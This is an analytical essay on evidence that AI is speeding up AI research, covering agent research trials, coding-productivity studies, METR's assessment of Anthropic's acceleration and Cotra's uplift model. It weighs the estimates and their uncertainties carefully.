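Many research questions come without a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for chips and full access to the web, where the answers had not been published. The researchers who had submitted the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the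 agents' papers.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Nine of the project's eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors', but the agents tested the most ambitious ones on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same weaknesses the human experts later found, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both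 agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own approach in mind and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them.

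The AI reviewers may matter more than the rejections. If a model can reliably recognise poor research, developers could use its judgements to train agents to do better research, much as they now use automatic tests to train agents to write better code. The AI reviewers in this experiment were right to be critical, but both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

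Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to do next. It collected 129 moments at which somebody working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model or the human proposed the better step. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. In a separate set of 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but it is still well behind researchers at their best. The tests also covered only decisions within existing projects, which are easier than deciding what to work on.

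How much these weaknesses slow AI progress depends on what kind of work that progress requires. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart. It says that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that Claude is already good at this. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is aimed at improving a known measure. If Anthropic is right, an agent that cannot write a publishable paper could still speed up AI development considerably.

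### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Agents did more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output, and people still set the priorities.

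The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. OpenAI found that over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Naam therefore counts only what the agents completed without help. They completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that for January to July as a whole, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, with little sign of improvement in July.

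Naam's reading and OpenAI's claim are compatible. An agent can get through several days' worth of work with occasional guidance and still fail, or need help, on one short task in seven. Naam's figure is a good measure of autonomy, which matters for whether AI could soon do research without human involvement, but a poor measure of how much time researchers save. It counts any task that needed help against the agent, even if one minute of correction saved somebody an afternoon. When OpenAI included tasks that agents completed with help, it found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths.

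Anthropic's records show faster improvement. In May 2026 Claude completed 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions without needing correction, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one case, Claude took two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a search that would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic and OpenAI sort and judge tasks differently, so their success rates aren't comparable. Both use AI to decide whether a task succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much of the work that is hardest to grade.

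### From written code to finished software

Outside the AI companies, there is enough data to measure the gains at each stage from writing code to releasing a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and also adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three at each stage.

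| Stage | Output with AI tools, relative to output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain disappeared in app stores, where more new apps have appeared since mid-2025 but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not risen. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether users need time to find them. The step from release to use hardly matters for AI research, because a laboratory's training code doesn't need customers. The drop in the gain between commits and releases is more relevant, because a laboratory also has to review, test and combine changes before they end up in a new model. However, the data do not cover software that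 companies write for internal use.

In June 2025, a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged and gave them unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that ended with Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers with colleagues in the same month and attribute only part of that increase, a 1.46-fold rise, to AI. Their estimates vary with the statistical method, and the developers weren't assigned to AI at random.

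Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This difference may help explain the result of METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. The gains also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

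The additional code had to be reviewed, and pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality held up, although defects can take longer to appear.

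Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar bottleneck in data from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after introducing agents, but did not complete significantly more of their planned tasks. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%.

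### Why large gains shrink

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 80 of them tenfold but doesn't speed up the other 20, which people work. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so it is about 3.6 times as fast overall, and the people's share of the hours rises from 20% to 71%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Lambert also applies to the supervision of agents.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI makes that share 10 times as fast | Limit if that share takes no time at all |
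|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 10 times | None |

Once AI does most of the coding, making it better at coding adds little. In the example, if AI did its 80 hours of work 100 times as fast instead of 10, the overall speedup would rise only from 3.6 to 4.8. If AI instead kept its tenfold speed but took over half of the remaining human work, the speedup would rise to 5.3. Progress from 3 to 52 on Anthropic's training-code task may therefore have changed the pace of research much less than a modest improvement in choosing experiments would.

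Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In the formula used earlier for labour and compute, with equal weights, even unlimited AI output would raise the result of one stage by at most 26% if human effort stayed the same. But companies can change how they work. Companies in Chen and Stratton's data had 14% more of their staff reviewing code, and the firm that aimed to double its output moved much of the reviewing to AI. Anthropic, where human review had also become a bottleneck, now has Claude check every proposed change. Anthropic calculates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

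Kwa (2026) instead infers gains in research productivity from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. If that code is as good and as concise as the older code, he argues, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Even if researchers' productivity did double, AI progress would speed up by less than a factor of two if they had to share the same compute for experiments.

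The arithmetic also allows for a sudden speedup later. If AI went from helping with 80% of research to helping with all of it, and still made that work ten times faster, research labour would become almost three times as productive over the course of that transition. Even if this happened only once, it could bring transformative AI much closer.

Outside researchers also usually test older models than the ones laboratories use. The data on the firm with the doubling target end in April 2026, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 by the time Kirgis and colleagues published their results for Opus 4.8. If time horizons double every four months, they almost triple during a half-year delay. Company staff work with models before the public can. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR examined Anthropic's own data in autumn 2026, it found a larger acceleration than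 the company had published, partly because it could include unreleased models.

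## Observation inside a laboratory: the METR assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff used Anthropic's internal data to study how fast its models were improving and how much AI contributed. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current speedup came from AI. Earlier estimates had been far lower, including Todd's figure of 1.2 in the spring. A doubled pace makes short timelines more plausible, but it could be either a new steady rate or the start of an intelligence explosion.

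### Access and redactions

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and data on merged code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews covered many topics but not the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of two employees who met with its team frequently and spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for it.

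In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even with the full evidence, METR's team members disagreed about how to interpret it.

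Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether it applies to every redaction. METR has some independence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

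### The size of the speedup

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15, close to the public trend in Epoch's index.

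The confidence interval assumes that METR analysed the scores correctly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. In its overall judgement, METR allows for this and would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3. A speed-up at the low end would make little difference to a near date, because at 1.3 times the old pace, two years of progress would take about 18 months.

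The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, the unreleased models make it hard to argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and then kept rising at the old rate. One could argue this from the public models alone.

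METR says 1.9 may be too high because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent trend would be only about 1.5 times that pace. The figure could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

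The concern about easily checked tasks is the most serious one for transformative AI, and it also applies to the other benchmark trends. METR says it is less certain how the speedup carries over to broader, less well-specified tasks.

### Whether AI caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic was still adding compute, but compute had also been growing during the slower period. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

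METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in the speedup when it began in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but could not explain why it has lasted.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have come from reinforcement learning, whose effect might have lasted. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and then continued at roughly the new rate. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because agents at that time were not good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024 but did so by about the same factor in late 2025, a change visible even in Epoch's public index. Each company has sped up once,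 so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

This would also explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. If Anthropic was partly catching up with methods that OpenAI already used, the industry would have sped up less than Anthropic did. However, METR examined only Anthropic from the inside, and other companies may also have unreleased models ahead of their public ones. In that case, 1.4 would be too low.

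OpenAI's experience shows that a faster pace can last long without much help from AI agents, so the persistence of Anthropic's speedup is weak evidence that AI is responsible. METR had better evidence, including data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and on which employees the company credited with its progress, and it still attributed most of the present speedup to AI. But Anthropic redacted the reasoning from the public version, so its readers cannot rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. If that explanation is correct, the faster pace could fade once reinforcement learning becomes expensive to expand, as Ord expects.

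### Cotra's conversion

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Cotra separates algorithms, which researchers improve, from training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the earlier progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra therefore starts with a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. The growth rates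 used earlier for the whole industry, threefold a year for algorithms and fivefold for compute, would require algorithms to improve about 3.5 times as fast.

Next, she separates labour from experiment compute. She assumes that they are equally important and combine in the simplest standard way, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute stays the same, doubling that pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

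Her last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the labour that was enough to double the pace at first is no longer enough to sustain that pace several months later. She guesses that the necessary uplift is now about 10, but says it could be substantially more or less.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten working days for every day that passes outside, with thinking, reading, writing and everything else sped up equally. This is different from each researcher gaining nine colleagues. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have got the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

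The table shows how much her second step depends on its inputs. The figures assume that AI caused the whole speedup and that algorithms and training compute previously contributed equally. The last three columns give the labour uplift needed, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, if labour accounts for two thirds, half or one third of the combined weight of labour and experiment compute.

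| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour weight of two thirds | Half (Cotra's assumption) | One third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.7 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 10 | 21 | 97 |

The answer ranges from about 2 to almost 100, so the conversion supports an uplift well above 2 more strongly than it supports one close to 10. The conversion also assumes that labour can replace experiment compute fairly easily. With the elasticity of 0.5 from an earlier example, no amount of extra labour could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about the size and cause of the speedup, either compute limits research less than that example suggests, or AI has helped researchers learn more from each experiment.

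### What Anthropic's staff report

In October, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their estimate had been about half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, and 4 times in April with Mythos Preview. Cotra notes that the October estimate is close to her own figure of about 10.

METR treats the staff estimates as very weak evidence. As Infobae explains, they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and one person's gain is not the same as a speedup of the whole company. Cotra's figure is also so uncertain that it could have matched almost any number the staff gave.

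People may also mean different things by their answers. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, explained that the April figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic was equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI and technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely, and said that believing it would radically shorten its timelines. Cotra's tenfold uplift has this same demanding meaning.

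Many people instead seem to report how much faster they finish the tasks they give to AI. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median reported gain was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for the value of their work. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed and exaggerated their gain by the same proportion, their 12x would become roughly 6x to 8x. That would still be a very large uplift, but the survey also gives reasons to doubt the 1.4x to 2x figures, so this correction may be too small.

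### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it applies to its own development. According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold when it sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Rodriguez says the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely.

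METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which METR later observed.

In the August report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests no longer distinguished between its best models. The LessWrong essay *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that Anthropic also found capabilities were growing faster than linearly, though still short of the doubling in its policy.

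In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR, which had read both the public and private versions of the August report, also found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports.

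Anthropic's published estimates then rose quickly. In September, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card (the technical document released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. In the card for Haiku 5.5, it estimated about 1.7, still below METR's 1.9.

A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development introduced another measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "led". That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. thezvi reports that Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

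The index probably explains only part of the present speedup. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speedup must therefore come from AI helping people with work they still lead. METR heard the same from staff, though it also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

By the autumn, Anthropic had changed its position on the threshold. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* dates the company's public stock-market filing to 26 October and an amended version to 2 November. Cotra quotes a statement in the filing that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, but she thinks it already has. The measured speedup of 1.9 is slightly below 2, but the policy also counts a speedup the company expects, and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. The main argument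 against her reading is that 2023–2025 may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic, in which case its fastest earlier rate was higher than the average METR used as a baseline.

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to the threshold.

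### Why a doubled pace needs growing uplift

In Cotra's model, a doubled pace of progress would not sustain itself if AI stayed only as useful as it is now, because faster progress also makes research harder more quickly.

Suppose that before the speedup, research staff grew 1.6-fold a year and experiment compute threefold, and that this growth was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. Total research input, the product of the two, then grew 4.8-fold a year. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, research also gets harder 2.5 times as fast, so total input has to grow by 4.8^2.5, or about 50-fold a year. Staff and compute still provide a 4.8-fold increase, so the uplift from AI must grow about tenfold a year just to maintain the new pace.

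With these numbers, the speedup requires an uplift of about 6 at the start, about 11 after three months and about 65 after a year. If AI had caused the entire speedup since October 2025, Anthropic's researchers would have needed an uplift far above even their own estimates. This supports METR's view that AI became the main cause only later, unless the difficulty of finding ideas is growing more slowly than the example assumes.

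The staff estimates rose from 4 to 12 in six months, which is equivalent to ninefold growth in a year. The example requires about that much growth for progress to continue at a constant, doubled rate, so even if the estimates are accurate, they don't show that progress will keep accelerating.

### A new steady rate

In the growth models described earlier, a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a lasting speedup. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implied a speedup of about 2.3 times, close to what METR found. On this reading, uplift keeps growing, but only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

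The AECI data fit this reading fairly well. METR describes them with a straight line whose slope changes once, in October 2025. dprkay prefers a fit in which scores jumped when Anthropic introduced the Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump adds to one year's progress without showing that the next year will be equally fast.

A steady rate of 29 points a year would be enough for AI to reach long time horizons very early. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so horizons would double about every two months. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026, they would reach a work-month in about April 2027 and a work-year in about November 2027. On the four-month trend, the same milestones would come in March 2028 and May 2029. The earlier dates assume that the AECI and the public index use comparable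 scales and that Naam's rule holds at the faster pace, which nobody has tested. Both sets of dates apply to well-specified software tasks.

### Compounding acceleration

In Cotra's other scenario, uplift rises faster than research gets harder, so the pace keeps increasing. She calculates that if acceleration compounds this way, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation leaves out any new obstacles that might appear.

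METR looked for such obstacles and saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It therefore considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed data, and it has little confidence in its current view. thezvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if nothing prevents further progress, it could continue at a constant doubled pace without accelerating further.

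Two small pieces of evidence point to compounding. Adding the newest models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, whereas models on the same trend line would have left it roughly unchanged, though the difference is well within the confidence interval. Anthropic also finished training three unreleased models in about four months, so the delay between improved models may be much shorter than the six months used in the earlier examples. dprkay suspects that two of the versions on METR's graph share their pretraining with models released on the same dates. If so, not all of them were complete turns of the feedback loop.

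### Telling the two apart

The simplest test is whether the AECI keeps rising in a straight line. The table shows how many points Anthropic's models would gain from October 2026 if the pace stayed at 29 points a year, doubled every twelve months, or doubled every four months.

| Months after October 2026 | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 12 months | Pace doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
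| 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 17 | 26 |
| 12 | 29 | 42 | 98 |

Slow compounding would be hard to see at first, because after six months it would add about three points, less than twice the gap dprkay found between models with the same date. Fast compounding would be obvious by spring 2027, because it would bring over six years of progress at the old pace within twelve months. Cotra's extrapolation requires this kind of curve.

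Records of research effort could give an earlier answer. If the labour and compute needed for each further gain in algorithmic efficiency rise faster than AI's uplift, the pace will level off even while benchmark scores look strong. If uplift rises faster, acceleration will continue. Anthropic has much of the necessary data, and METR saw the company's history of efficiency gains. But there is still no good measure of uplift, because the existing ones rely on staff opinions, the amount of code produced, or ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic could measure uplift better by randomly assigning some research projects to older models and comparing the results, though people who depend on the newest model might resist, as they did in METR's trials.

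Other laboratories offer another test, particularly of nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI already had its speedup from reasoning models in 2024, and its researchers now use agents heavily. If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's progress should speed up again once its unreleased models are included. If OpenAI instead stays on its trend since 2024, Anthropic's doubling looks more like a delayed, one-time gain.
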